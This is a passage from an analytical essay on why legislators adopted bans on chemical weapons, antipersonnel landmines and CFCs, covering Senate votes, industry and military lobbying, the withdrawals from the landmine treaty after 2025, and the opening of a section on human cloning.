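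The chemical industry supported the Convention in both 1996 and 1997, so its support cannot explain why the outcome changed, but the Convention might have failed without it. Chemical companies had helped design and test the inspections. Like the makers of CFCs a decade earlier, they had a commercial reason to want an agreement, because the Convention would restrict their trade if the United States stayed out. Helms and his allies warned that inspections would ruin American businesses and expose trade secrets. Smithson credits company officials with telling senators plainly that this was untrue. When critics claimed that small firms opposed the Convention, the small-business federation they had cited denied it.

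Military support for the Convention grew between September 1996 and April 1997. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had favoured it all along, but in September its opponents produced a letter signed by more than fifty former officials, including former defence secretaries, and its supporters had no comparable list. By April, a group of business executives had recruited seventeen retired commanders to support the Convention, including two who had signed the opponents' letter. The commanders told senators that American forces could respond to a gas attack without using gas. Smithson thought senators paid particular attention to these officers and to the chemical companies.

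The influence of voters is harder to assess. In February 1997, a poll of 1,000 adults, which Parachini's coalition commissioned from one Democratic and one Republican firm, found 84 percent in favour of the Convention and 13 percent against. Opponents produced their own poll, which described the treaty differently and found a majority against. An administration official told Parachini that the coalition's poll had led Helms to drop some demands. More than 30,000 customers of a politically active telephone company also sent messages to the Senate, and several offices reported heavy mail in the last weeks, whereas there had been almost none in 1996. Parachini concedes that the mail's effect is difficult to measure. Senator Connie Mack's vote suggests that public pressure had limits. He voted against the treaty even though Parachini's allies had sent him thirteen editorials from eight Florida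 newspapers, none of them hostile to it.

The most important change was probably that the Convention now had a fixed start date. On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the sixty-fifth country to ratify, which meant that the Convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Delay had been the opponents' best tactic, but it could now leave the United States outside a treaty already in force, and the White House began to work seriously for a vote.

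The deadline also allowed opponents to demand more concessions. Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and could keep the treaty there. Even if it left the committee, scheduling a debate normally required every senator's consent. In March, Helms threatened to hold the treaty until the administration accepted his changes. Negotiators eventually agreed on 28 conditions, one of which forbids inspectors to take samples out of the United States for analysis. Michael Krepon feared that China, Russia and Iran would copy that restriction.

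The administration also made concessions unrelated to chemical weapons. It agreed to fold two foreign-policy agencies and parts of a third into the State Department, which Helms had wanted for years, and to give the committee a say over unpaid dues to the United Nations. Clinton denied that these concessions were linked to the treaty, but his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters that in their place he wouldn't believe that either. On 17 April, the Senate's leaders announced a date for the treaty vote, and the Senate passed a Republican bill against chemical weapons in the United States, which let members cite action against chemical weapons however they voted on the treaty.

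Two days before the final vote, only 56 senators were firmly in favour. Bob Dole then endorsed the treaty, which his opposition as the Republican presidential candidate had helped to block in September. Clinton promised to consider withdrawing from it if other countries abused it. Trent Lott, the majority leader, announced his support on the last day. Republicans voted 29 to 26 in favour, with Helms among those opposed.

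Krepon thinks the treaty would probably have failed without Lott. Smithson gives Lott little credit for the final tally and much more to his fellow Republicans John McCain and Richard Lugar, who sent his colleagues seventeen letters explaining the treaty. These judgements are partly compatible, because Lott controlled whether a vote took place, while Lugar and McCain tried to persuade undecided Republicans. Perhaps few minds changed, and most of those Republicans would have voted yes whenever a vote became unavoidable.

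### Did senators only ban what the Army no longer wanted?

A sceptic could argue that the Senate came to accept a ban because chemical weapons were not very useful. *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes a Politico article, according to which militaries resist bans on weapons that kill effectively and accept bans on weapons "that they don't need". Gas blew back on the troops who released it, and masks soon made it less effective. It killed about 91,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1 percent of the military dead. By 1997 the Army was already destroying its stockpile, and no senator was asking for more nerve gas. That same year, the US government refused to sign the treaty banning landmines, which its commanders still wanted.

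The objection explains why the Pentagon tolerated the Convention, but it explains less about the Senate. Low military value may have been necessary for the Senate's consent, though it was plainly not enough. In the 1920s the Army had little attachment to gas. Its wartime chief of staff, Peyton March, called gas warfare "barbarous", and the armed forces acquired no gas weapons between 1922 and 1937, according to the encyclopedia article *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. The Senate still would not ban their use. By 1997 chemical weapons were all but abandoned, yet the Convention almost failed to get out of committee.

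Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) argues that gas was set apart from other weapons partly by an accident of history. Governments meeting at The Hague in 1899 agreed not to use shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had made much use of them. Later agreements repeated the prohibition until abstaining became part of what it meant to be a civilised country. Price denies that gas was so useless, or so uniquely cruel, that states were bound to reject it. Armies have tolerated many weapons that were unreliable at first. Zanders's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) similarly argues that by making the use of chemical weapons illegitimate, the Protocol laid the foundation for eliminating stockpiles decades later, though it did not limit them itself.

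The best evidence for Price's argument in the Senate's history is how opponents' arguments changed. In the 1920s they told the public that gas was a humane weapon. In 1997 they said that the Convention would not cover Iraq and North Korea, that inspectors couldn't verify it and that it would burden business, and they proposed a ban of their own. McCain warned that Republicans did not want to become known as "the group that's in favor of chemical weapons". General Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led American forces in the Gulf War, did not want the country grouped with Libya and North Korea. It is hard to see why a senator would fear being seen as favoring chemical weapons if only their usefulness mattered.

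The taboo does not explain other parts of the record well. Disgust at gas was at least as strong in 1926, when the Senate refused to act on it, and it did not stop half the Senate from voting for binary weapons in 1983. A norm that builds up over a century also does little to explain why a treaty failed in September 1996 and passed in April 1997. The taboo is also not fully separate from the military explanation, because stigma makes the weapon less useful. An army that never expects to use gas first will train with it less, and allies who find it repugnant won't store it. By 1997 chemical weapons were both stigmatized and militarily unnecessary, so they are a poor case for deciding which mattered more.

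## How legislators took up landmines and why some later reversed

Landmines are a better test of whether legislators ban only weapons that armies no longer want, because armies still relied on mines when the first restrictions passed. An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on it or trips a wire. Commanders use these mines to slow attackers, steer them toward prepared guns, and stop them from removing antitank mines by hand. The mines stay live after the war ends. By common estimates in the mid-1990s, about 110 million were in the ground in 62 countries, killing or maiming some 26,000 people a year.

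Before 1992 no country had a law against even exporting them. By December 1997, 122 governments had signed a treaty that bans them outright.

### An export ban as the first vote

The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, an aid group, began fitting artificial legs in Cambodia in 1991. *Influence and Outcome* (Chester 1999), a master's thesis by an Army officer, describes how the group's director, Bobby Muller, decided that clinics could not keep up with the injuries and in 1992 asked Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Representative Lane Evans of Illinois for help. Leahy needed little persuading. He and his wife, a nurse, had seen mine victims on their travels, and a fund he set up in the foreign aid budget had been paying for artificial limbs since 1989. Muller's choice of an already sympathetic ally fits Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying.

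On 30 July 1992 Senator Leahy introduced a bill to halt exports of antipersonnel mines for one year. It had 34 co-sponsors, four of them Republicans. The bill never became law on its own, but Leahy added the moratorium to the annual defence bill, which President Bush signed in October. Leahy's office, in *Landmines & Cluster Munitions*, describes the moratorium as the first law by any government against exporting the weapon.

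Leahy told Porth in an August 1997 interview for a US government journal that the export moratorium had passed over strong Pentagon opposition. As weapons bans go, it was still an easy vote. Human Rights Watch counted 4.4 million American mines exported between 1969 and 1992, or fewer than 200,000 a year, and State Department officials later wrote that the moratorium would have "little if any practical impact" because the United States was a minor exporter. The moratorium was also temporary and did not restrict the Army's own mines, so a senator could vote against landmines without taking anything away from American soldiers.

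Leahy asked for a three-year extension in 1993. The sponsors of U.S. Congress' *Landmine Moratorium Extension Act of 1993* (1993) included the Senate leaders of both parties, George Mitchell and Bob Dole. The Senate voted 100 to 0 for the extension, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 258*. That December the Clinton administration wrote to 40 exporting countries asking them to join the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *100 Million Potential Killers*.

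The Senate was less united once a proposal affected American forces. In August 1995 Leahy proposed a one-year moratorium on the use of mines, with an exception for marked and monitored minefields along international borders. The Senate passed it by 67 to 27, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs 1-Year Ban on Land Mines*. Two years earlier, no senator had opposed Leahy's landmine proposal. Republicans had won control of the Senate in between, so some of the change may be partisan, but the restriction on the Army seems the likelier reason for most of it. The moratorium became law in February 1996 and was not due to start until 1999. By August 1998 the administration had asked Congress to repeal it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*.

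### What came before the publicity

Most of the famous episodes in the history of the landmine ban happened too late to explain why legislators first took an interest, although people often credit the ban to a global campaign and Princess Diana.

| Episode | Date | What legislators had already done |
|---|---|---|
| Six organisations form the International Campaign to Ban Landmines | October 1992 | Congress was enacting the export moratorium that month |
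| Retired American commanders publish a letter to the president | April 1996 | The Senate had voted to restrict exports and use, and Belgium had banned mines |
| Princess Diana visits Angola | January 1997 | Canada had already invited governments to sign a treaty that December |
| The campaign wins the Nobel Peace Prize | October 1997 | Sixty senators had sponsored a ban, and diplomats had agreed the treaty text |

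Muller's foundation, one of the six founders of the International Campaign, started the work in Congress, but the Campaign itself cannot have. It is less clear whether the Red Cross influenced the first laws. Its surgeons were publishing descriptions of mine injuries early enough to have done so, by the early 1990s, but Leahy and Muller both traced their own involvement to meeting victims. The clearest Red Cross contribution was to the diplomatic timetable. Together with the International Campaign and a French group, Handicap International, it pressed France to ask in 1993 for a review of the existing mine treaty, a weak 1980 agreement that limited how armies could use mines. The review opened in Vienna in September 1995, and governments had to arrive with a position.

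In March 1995 Belgium's parliament passed the first national law to ban antipersonnel mines altogether. Belgium bordered only NATO allies, so the law probably did little to weaken its defences. At Vienna, France announced that it would stop making mines and begin destroying its stocks, and Austria renounced their use. Leahy then complained in the Congressional Record that the United States "lagged behind several countries". Each country that acted gave campaigners elsewhere an example to cite, which may be why restrictions came in a burst, as Baumgartner and Jones would predict.

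The commanders' letter appeared in the New York Times on 3 April 1996. Muller's foundation had drafted it, and Chester counts 14 signatures, including Norman Schwarzkopf's. The Senate had already voted, so the officers were trying to persuade President Clinton. They told him that mines were "not essential" and that a ban would not make American forces less safe.

Congress had been legislating on mines for more than four years when Diana walked through a partly cleared minefield in front of photographers. The pictures probably reached far more people than any hearing had, and they may have made it more embarrassing for an undecided government to refuse the treaty.

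### A treaty without the holdouts

Campaigners wanted a ban with no exceptions but could not get one through the usual United Nations talks, where every government had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, held a conference in Ottawa for 50 governments and 24 observers. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how he surprised them at the close by inviting them back in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Governments that wanted a total ban would write it among themselves, and any that disagreed could stay away.

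This was a change of venue of the kind Baumgartner and Jones describe, but the landmine treaty bound its members without binding the armies they had most reason to worry about, because Russia, China and the United States never joined. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and they cannot attach reservations.

### Why the United States stayed out

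American politicians had done as much as anyone to start the push to ban landmines. In September 1994, Clinton called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines in a speech at the United Nations. By August 1997, 60 senators were sponsoring a bill by Leahy and the Republican Chuck Hagel to end new American deployments of the mines from 2000. Leahy said he had approached nearly every senator in person, and that every senator who had fought in Vietnam had signed on. Their experience gave them a reason to support the bill, as did the deployment of American troops to mined areas of Bosnia in December 1995. In the Congressional Record, one supporter cited a Defense Department estimate that mines had caused a third of the Army's casualties in Vietnam.

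Military leaders had two main objections to a ban. First, mines along the Korean border were part of the plan to slow a North Korean invasion. Second, a ban would have disabled newer American systems that aircraft and artillery could scatter and that destroyed themselves after a set time. These systems included antipersonnel mines to keep enemy soldiers from clearing the antitank mines. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the draft treaty already allowed protective devices attached to an antitank mine. An American official told Salon (1997) that the United States had only wanted to add "or near", and that the other governments had refused. Leahy, who had been in Oslo, told the Senate that the failure was avoidable.

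The Pentagon had wavered before that. In March 1996 General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered a review of the military's opposition to a ban, and a senior official quoted him as "inclined to eliminate" the mines. The heads of the Army and the Marine Corps argued hardest for keeping at least some. Clinton was running for re-election against Dole, a wounded veteran, and was open to attack over his lack of military service. On 16 May, six weeks after the commanders' letter, Clinton announced a policy that favoured a global ban at some later date but in the meantime kept self-destructing mines everywhere and all types in Korea. Chester concludes that the united position of the foreign-policy agencies outweighed outside pressure that could hardly have been stronger.

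A year later, retired commanders seem to have helped win the Senate vote on chemical weapons. They probably had more influence this time because the serving chiefs supported the treaty, so the retired officers were confirming what senators heard from the Pentagon rather than contradicting it, as they had on landmines. This suggests that retired officers persuade best when serving ones agree with them, but two cases are too few to establish that, particularly as the landmine letter was addressed to the president and the chemical weapons campaign to senators.

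Companies had a small part in the dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that nineteen American firms had renounced involvement in making the mines, that others had refused to do so, and that nobody had made them in the United States since 1996. The small, well-organised group with much to lose was the Army, whereas Wilson's theory leads us to look for an industry defending its profits.

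Clinton did not sign the treaty, so the Senate never voted on it. The Senate bill's 60 co-sponsors might have been enough to overcome a filibuster, but the House version's 145, out of 435 members, were far short of the number needed to override a veto. The administration instead set a goal of signing the treaty in 2006 if it had found alternatives to the mines by then, but no president has signed it.

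The United States nevertheless came close to complying with the treaty for a long time. Leahy argued in the Congressional Record's *Morning Business* (2014) that American forces had fought two long wars without laying mines because the political consequences, especially in Afghanistan, would have been "prohibitive". He had an interest in believing this, and the military also had other weapons it could use instead. If he was right, the treaty restrained the United States even though it had refused to join.

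### Five countries leave

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, and all five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities over the following months. Poland's exit, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the governments cited the "security situation in our region". All five countries are on or near Russia's border, and Russia has used mines widely since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry has complained that this created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", because the treaty bound only the defender.

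Ukraine could not withdraw, because a member that is at war when its notice of withdrawal expires remains bound until the war ends, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty. Canada and the United Nations reply that the treaty does not allow suspension.

Withdrawals from the mine ban treaty are leading to new mine production. Finland and Poland plan to manufacture millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Writing for a group that campaigns against armed violence, Overton warned in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (2026) that the purchase would reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

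Legislators in these countries reversed because they changed their estimates of how likely an invasion was and how much mines would help against it. They did not need to change their minds about what mines do to civilians, and the evidence of harm was, if anything, growing. The International Campaign counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most in five years, and about 84 percent of them were civilians. The Pentagon had made much the same military argument about Korea in 1997. In both cases, a particular border and an enemy outside the treaty mattered more than the humanitarian case, even to politicians who accepted that case. This supports the sceptic's view that a ban lasts only while armies can do without the weapon.

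A dangerous border does not fully explain the withdrawals, though. Norway, where diplomats finished the treaty's text, also borders Russia and has stayed in. Lebanon joined in May 2026, after repeated wars with Israel. Finland and Poland had been reluctant members from the start and did not join until 2012, so the threat may have had the most effect where commitment was already weak. That would not explain the Baltic states, which joined between 2003 and 2005. The five countries also moved to leave at nearly the same time, so none faced the embarrassment of leaving alone.

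The treaty did slow them down. Members must give six months' notice before leaving, and all five did so. They had also destroyed their stockpiles, roughly a million mines in Finland's case, so once they left they could legally use mines but no longer had any. A ban that requires destroying stockpiles may therefore keep a weapon out of use after legislators vote to end the ban, until production is rebuilt. That delay is short compared with the decades a treaty is meant to cover.

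The treaty still has 162 members after the exits, because Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined as others left. That number is weak evidence of how committed the members are, because most of them do not expect an invasion and their legislators have never had to choose between the ban and a weapon their generals were asking for.

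## How CFCs came to be banned

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nontoxic chemicals that companies were using by the early 1970s to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam insulation and clean electronics. The case against them began as a calculation. When Congress first considered restricting CFCs, no one could identify a person they had harmed, whereas senators could meet victims of gas and landmines.

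The British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Then, in June 1974, Molina and Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, predicted in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, because nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Ultraviolet light there splits CFCs and frees chlorine. Albritton, a government atmospheric scientist, writes in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that one chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer, and probably harm to crops and wildlife.

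Nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975) estimated that CFCs had so far reduced ozone by 0.5 to 1 percent, which is less than its natural variation. The task force thought that only a fall of 5 to 10 percent, lasting several years, would reliably point to a human cause, so waiting for proof by measurement would have meant waiting for roughly ten times the estimated damage. The loss would also keep growing for about a decade after all releases stopped, and recovery could take a century or more.

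### The ban on spray cans

Congress held its first hearings on CFCs in December 1974, six months after the paper. Ozone was already a political subject in Washington because of an earlier debate over supersonic airliners, which is where *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* begins its account. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and in June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in aerosols. That same month Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, according to NJIT's timeline, *Additional Dates of Interest*.

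Other consumer brands followed Johnson Wax, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for research, some of which it was helping to fund. It pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", which left open what would count as credible or significant. A spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans and contributed over $8 billion a year to the economy.

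Public pressure did not persuade the Senate at first. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from the environmental policy institute IGSD, credits consumer boycotts with helping to save the ozone layer, and accounts of the period mention heavy mail to Congress. But on 5 August 1976 the Senate voted 64 to 28 against an amendment by Bob Packwood of Oregon to ban CFC sprays from 1978 unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found no significant risk.

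A month later the National Academy of Sciences confirmed Molina and Rowland's theory. Accounts of its policy advice differ. According to NJIT, the Academy advised the government to postpone regulation, but according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1976 Scorecard Vote* (1976), it recommended tough restrictions without a deadline. In October the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration proposed to phase out CFC sprays. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to require the EPA to regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer. Rabin, in *Ozone Depletion Revisited*, presents this sequence as a sign of how heavily the government relied on the Academy. The federal government banned nonessential aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978.

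Spray sales were already falling when senators rejected Packwood's amendment, so the Academy's report explains the later change better than falling sales do. The report probably influenced the agencies too, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission had refused to act in July 1975 for lack of evidence. But the measures before Congress also differed, since Packwood's amendment would have imposed a ban that the EPA could lift, whereas the 1977 law left the decision to the EPA. Congress never voted for the aerosol ban itself, which fits Arnold's expectation that legislators avoid imposing costs that voters can trace to them.

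### Why interest faded

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend controls to other uses and eventually ban CFCs altogether. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe think the Alliance was hardly necessary, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were out of spray cans.

The forecasts had also become less alarming. Before the EPA's proposal, the Academy had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent. It lowered that to between 5 and 9 percent in March 1982, as NJIT records, and later to between 2 and 4 percent. World production of CFCs had stopped growing, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to add regulations. In its 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had opposed further rules in these years because any depletion would be gradual and research seemed likely to settle the question soon.

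DuPont also stopped funding its work on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that substitutes could not compete because they cost more. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, says the company stopped because it knew the Reagan White House would not press it. Both explanations can be true, because customers had no reason to pay for a more expensive chemical unless a law made the cheap one scarce.

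The aerosol ban had ended the most visible use of CFCs but had not covered the others. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the CFCs that Americans no longer sprayed. Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, judges the national spray-can bans inadequate.

### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

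In May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, a loss far larger and faster than anyone had predicted. Many people remember this discovery as the cause of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs.

The report of the ozone hole cannot have started the negotiations, because governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, a treaty on ozone research and monitoring, two months earlier, on 22 March 1985. They had failed to agree on limits for CFCs, but they had already planned to return to the subject and, if possible, adopt limits in 1987.

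The ozone hole was not part of the formal argument for the treaty either. Albritton says nobody offered it as a rationale because scientists had not agreed on its cause. Delegates discussed other ozone measurements, but scientists disagreed about those too. Some pointed to satellite data showing large losses at high altitudes. Others replied that satellite sensors drift, that volcanic dust distorts some ground readings, and that six or seven years is too short a period to establish a trend.

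The treaty was based mainly on models of ozone loss. They predicted that if CFC output kept growing by 3 percent a year, the ozone layer would lose an average of about 10 percent in less than 75 years. Freezing output would hold the average loss to 2 percent or less, but the loss would still reach 4 percent at the latitude of Madrid and as much as 7 percent at that of Oslo. Delegates who cared about northern countries therefore had a reason to want deep cuts. CFCs also stay in the air for about a century, so a modest early cut would do more good than a drastic late one.

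The ozone hole probably had more influence outside the talks. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because a hole frightens people in a way that a declining trend does not. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, said that society could not go on experimenting with the atmosphere. But CFC production was growing again by then and the EPA faced a court deadline, so we can't attribute the change in mood to the hole alone. The aerosol ban had also shown that a government could restrict CFCs without such a discovery.

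### Why DuPont changed sides

The court deadline came from the 1977 law, which set a low threshold for action. The EPA had to propose controls on anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency. *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (Benedick, 1987), a set of State Department papers circulated by the chief American negotiator, shows that the settlement required the EPA to propose a decision by May 1987 and make it final by November. Without a treaty, American companies might face strict rules that their foreign competitors escaped. This had happened after 1978, when European firms kept selling CFCs for sprays and American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market.

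In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled the effects of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not grow. On 16 September the Alliance dropped its total opposition to controls and called for a global limit on growth, and DuPont then announced that it had changed its position too.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was mainly pursuing its economic interests. CFCs had earned it little since the late 1970s. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But nobody would buy substitutes while CFCs were freely available. Users had little reason to object. If the CFCs in a $600 refrigerator cost $2, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, which most buyers would barely notice. In Wilson's terms this was client politics,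 except that the cheaper competing product to be banned was DuPont's own.

Company officials said they had followed the science. DuPont's patent ran out in the 1950s, according to Phoenix New Times' *Freon Easy*, so self-interest in an expiring patent cannot explain why the company turned against CFCs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* quotes a DuPont manager saying that firms in this industry profit "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", but he said this about twenty years later and may have been describing what the company had since learned. Falkner (2005) questions how far corporate power explains the treaty.

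In 1987, DuPont seemed in no hurry to replace CFCs. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Greenpeace quotes DuPont's testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Smith (1998), however, says DuPont lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a stronger treaty to be agreed quickly. Both accounts could be accurate if the company wanted international limits largely to avoid domestic ones.

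The self-interest account also has trouble explaining when DuPont came to support a treaty. CFCs were just as unprofitable in 1982 as in 1986, and DuPont already knew of several substitutes, yet in 1982 it was cutting its research on the substitutes. By 1986 regulation looked much more likely, and the company's own scientists were predicting ozone loss. Profit may explain why DuPont supported a treaty once it expected controls, but not why it expected them. That expectation came partly from a law Congress had passed in 1977.

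### Hats, sunglasses and the Senate

Congress was pressing the administration well before the treaty was finished. Benedick testified to a House committee in March 1987. Draft testimony held by the Reagan Library (1987) shows the EPA was preparing to present its cost and benefit estimates to two Senate subcommittees in mid-May.

Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opposition inside the cabinet. He suggested that the administration consider a publicity campaign urging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that several groups demanded his resignation and that conservationists called the idea the "Ray-Ban Plan". One campaigner pointed out that crops and fish would not be wearing sunglasses. Hodel retreated, saying the plan was only one of several options, according to TIME's *Environment*.

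On 5 June, a week after the story broke, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging the United States to negotiate a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 percent in the chemicals and their virtual elimination. Govinfo's *Ozone*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists a letter from Hodel among that day's entries. The ridicule may have made a "no" vote more embarrassing, but the hearings came before his remark, so the remark can't have drawn senators to the subject.

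The resolution did not bind the president, but officials used it. Four days later, Benedick listed it in a briefing for the deputy secretary of state, along with the court case and pending bills that would cut American use by up to 95 percent regardless of what other countries did. He warned that retreating from a strong treaty would risk a "domestic political backlash" and unilateral controls, which he called the worst outcome for American industry. The briefing is unusually good evidence of congressional influence because it shows an official using the threat of legislation to argue his case inside the government before the decision was made.

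The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) published a May 1987 analysis by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical. The economists estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits around 100 times the costs, and that another 30 percent cut would save 78,700 more lives. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. By 24 June he had approved every position that the State Department and the EPA wanted. The Archive considers this shift something of a mystery, but suggests that Secretary of State George Shultz and the economists swayed him. It also notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration. Thomas later told TIME that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that business was on board and that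 a market existed for alternatives.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels, then required cuts of 20 percent by 1994 and 50 percent by 1999. Reagan sent it to the Senate that December (message held by the Reagan Library). The Senate consented to ratification by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*, 1988). The debate lasted two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*.

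### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

Strong evidence of actual harm came after governments adopted the treaty. Soon afterwards, aircraft measurements linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole. A report by the international Ozone Trends Panel, dated the day after the Senate vote, found that the northern hemisphere had already lost between 1.7 and 3 percent of its ozone, and up to 6 percent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would aim to phase out the most damaging CFCs completely, which brought in $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

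A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of that decision. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had already committed to substitutes in 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules. Both accounts may be true, because managers who had settled the commercial question two years earlier had less need to discuss it again.

With DuPont, the largest producer, in favour, governments agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. That year the US Senate voted 80 to 16 for an amendment by Al Gore on reducing ozone-depleting chemicals (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 33*), and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 wrote the phase-out into American law. Congress also restricted HCFCs, less harmful relatives of CFCs that DuPont had hoped to sell as substitutes, and taxed away some of the profit that producers would have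 made from scarcity. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, which DuPont had not wanted either. Supporting the ban had been a gamble for the company, and it proved less profitable than planned.

President George H. W. Bush later moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995. In September 1995, two House Republicans, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, proposed bills to delay or cancel the phase-out. Members disputed the science at a House subcommittee hearing that month, according to AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995). Neither bill became law. Many companies had already paid to convert, so they had much less to gain from repeal than they would have had in 1987. By contrast, the countries that later left the landmine treaty had no replacement they trusted as much as mines.

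### Did scientific consensus come first?

The answer depends on what scientists had to agree about.

| Decision | What scientists broadly supported | What they had not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon's aerosol ban, June 1975 | Calculations by several independent groups | Whether the ozone layer had lost anything |
| Federal aerosol ban, 1978 | The basic theory, confirmed by the National Academy | How large the eventual loss would be |
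| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Models predicting large losses if CFC use kept growing | Whether the measurements were reliable, and what caused the hole |
| US phase-out law, 1990 | Measured losses, and chlorine's role in the hole | Why northern losses were larger than predicted |

Scientists agreed on a forecast of damage before the federal ban and the treaty, but they did not agree that damage had been observed until after both. The political scientist Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, is therefore right to reject the story that politicians acted only once scientists had put the matter beyond doubt. According to an article published by Dialogue Earth, politicians no longer needed certainty to justify action once companies had developed substitutes. That fits the phase-out better than the original treaty. Shultz thought industry could make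 the first 20 percent cut with existing products but would need new ones for the next 30 percent.

Scholars disagree about how the science had its effect. Haas credits an epistemic community of experts. His list of its members, reproduced in UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Benedick and John Negroponte, the assistant secretary of state above him. Counting the negotiators as experts makes the theory hard to test, because any diplomatic success then counts as a success for the epistemic community. In his later history, Benedick stresses science, an informed public and a willingness to act under uncertainty. In his 1987 briefing, he gave far more space to American credibility and the threat of domestic rules, though he was writing for officials who cared about both.

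Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, doubts that experts gave governments a single message to follow. She emphasises "knowledge brokers", the people who select and frame research for decision-makers. According to a review of the book, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, she sees competition between bodies of knowledge as critical to the outcome. In the models presented at Montreal, for example, the global average made a freeze look nearly sufficient, while the figures for northern latitudes supported deep cuts, so much depended on which numbers an official saw first.

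Edward Parson, who wrote a later history of the ozone treaties, gives more weight to formal scientific assessments than to individual discoveries. Albritton's account supports this view. Policymakers at Montreal relied on a 1986 report with about 200 contributing scientists, which they valued because it was international and authoritative. The Academy's reports also fit Parson's view, since regulation advanced after its 1976 report and stalled when it lowered its estimates in the early 1980s. The 1986 report is a less clear case, because the ozone hole and the lawsuit were already pushing governments in the same direction when it appeared.

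## Why human cloning and germline editing drew fast attention but uneven laws

A House subcommittee met to discuss cloning people on 5 March 1997, ten days after The Observer reported that a Scottish laboratory had produced Dolly, a cloned sheep. Congress had taken six months to hold its first hearings on CFCs after chemists warned about them. Nobody had cloned a person when the subcommittee met, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has since. The House later voted twice for a ban, but Congress never enacted one.

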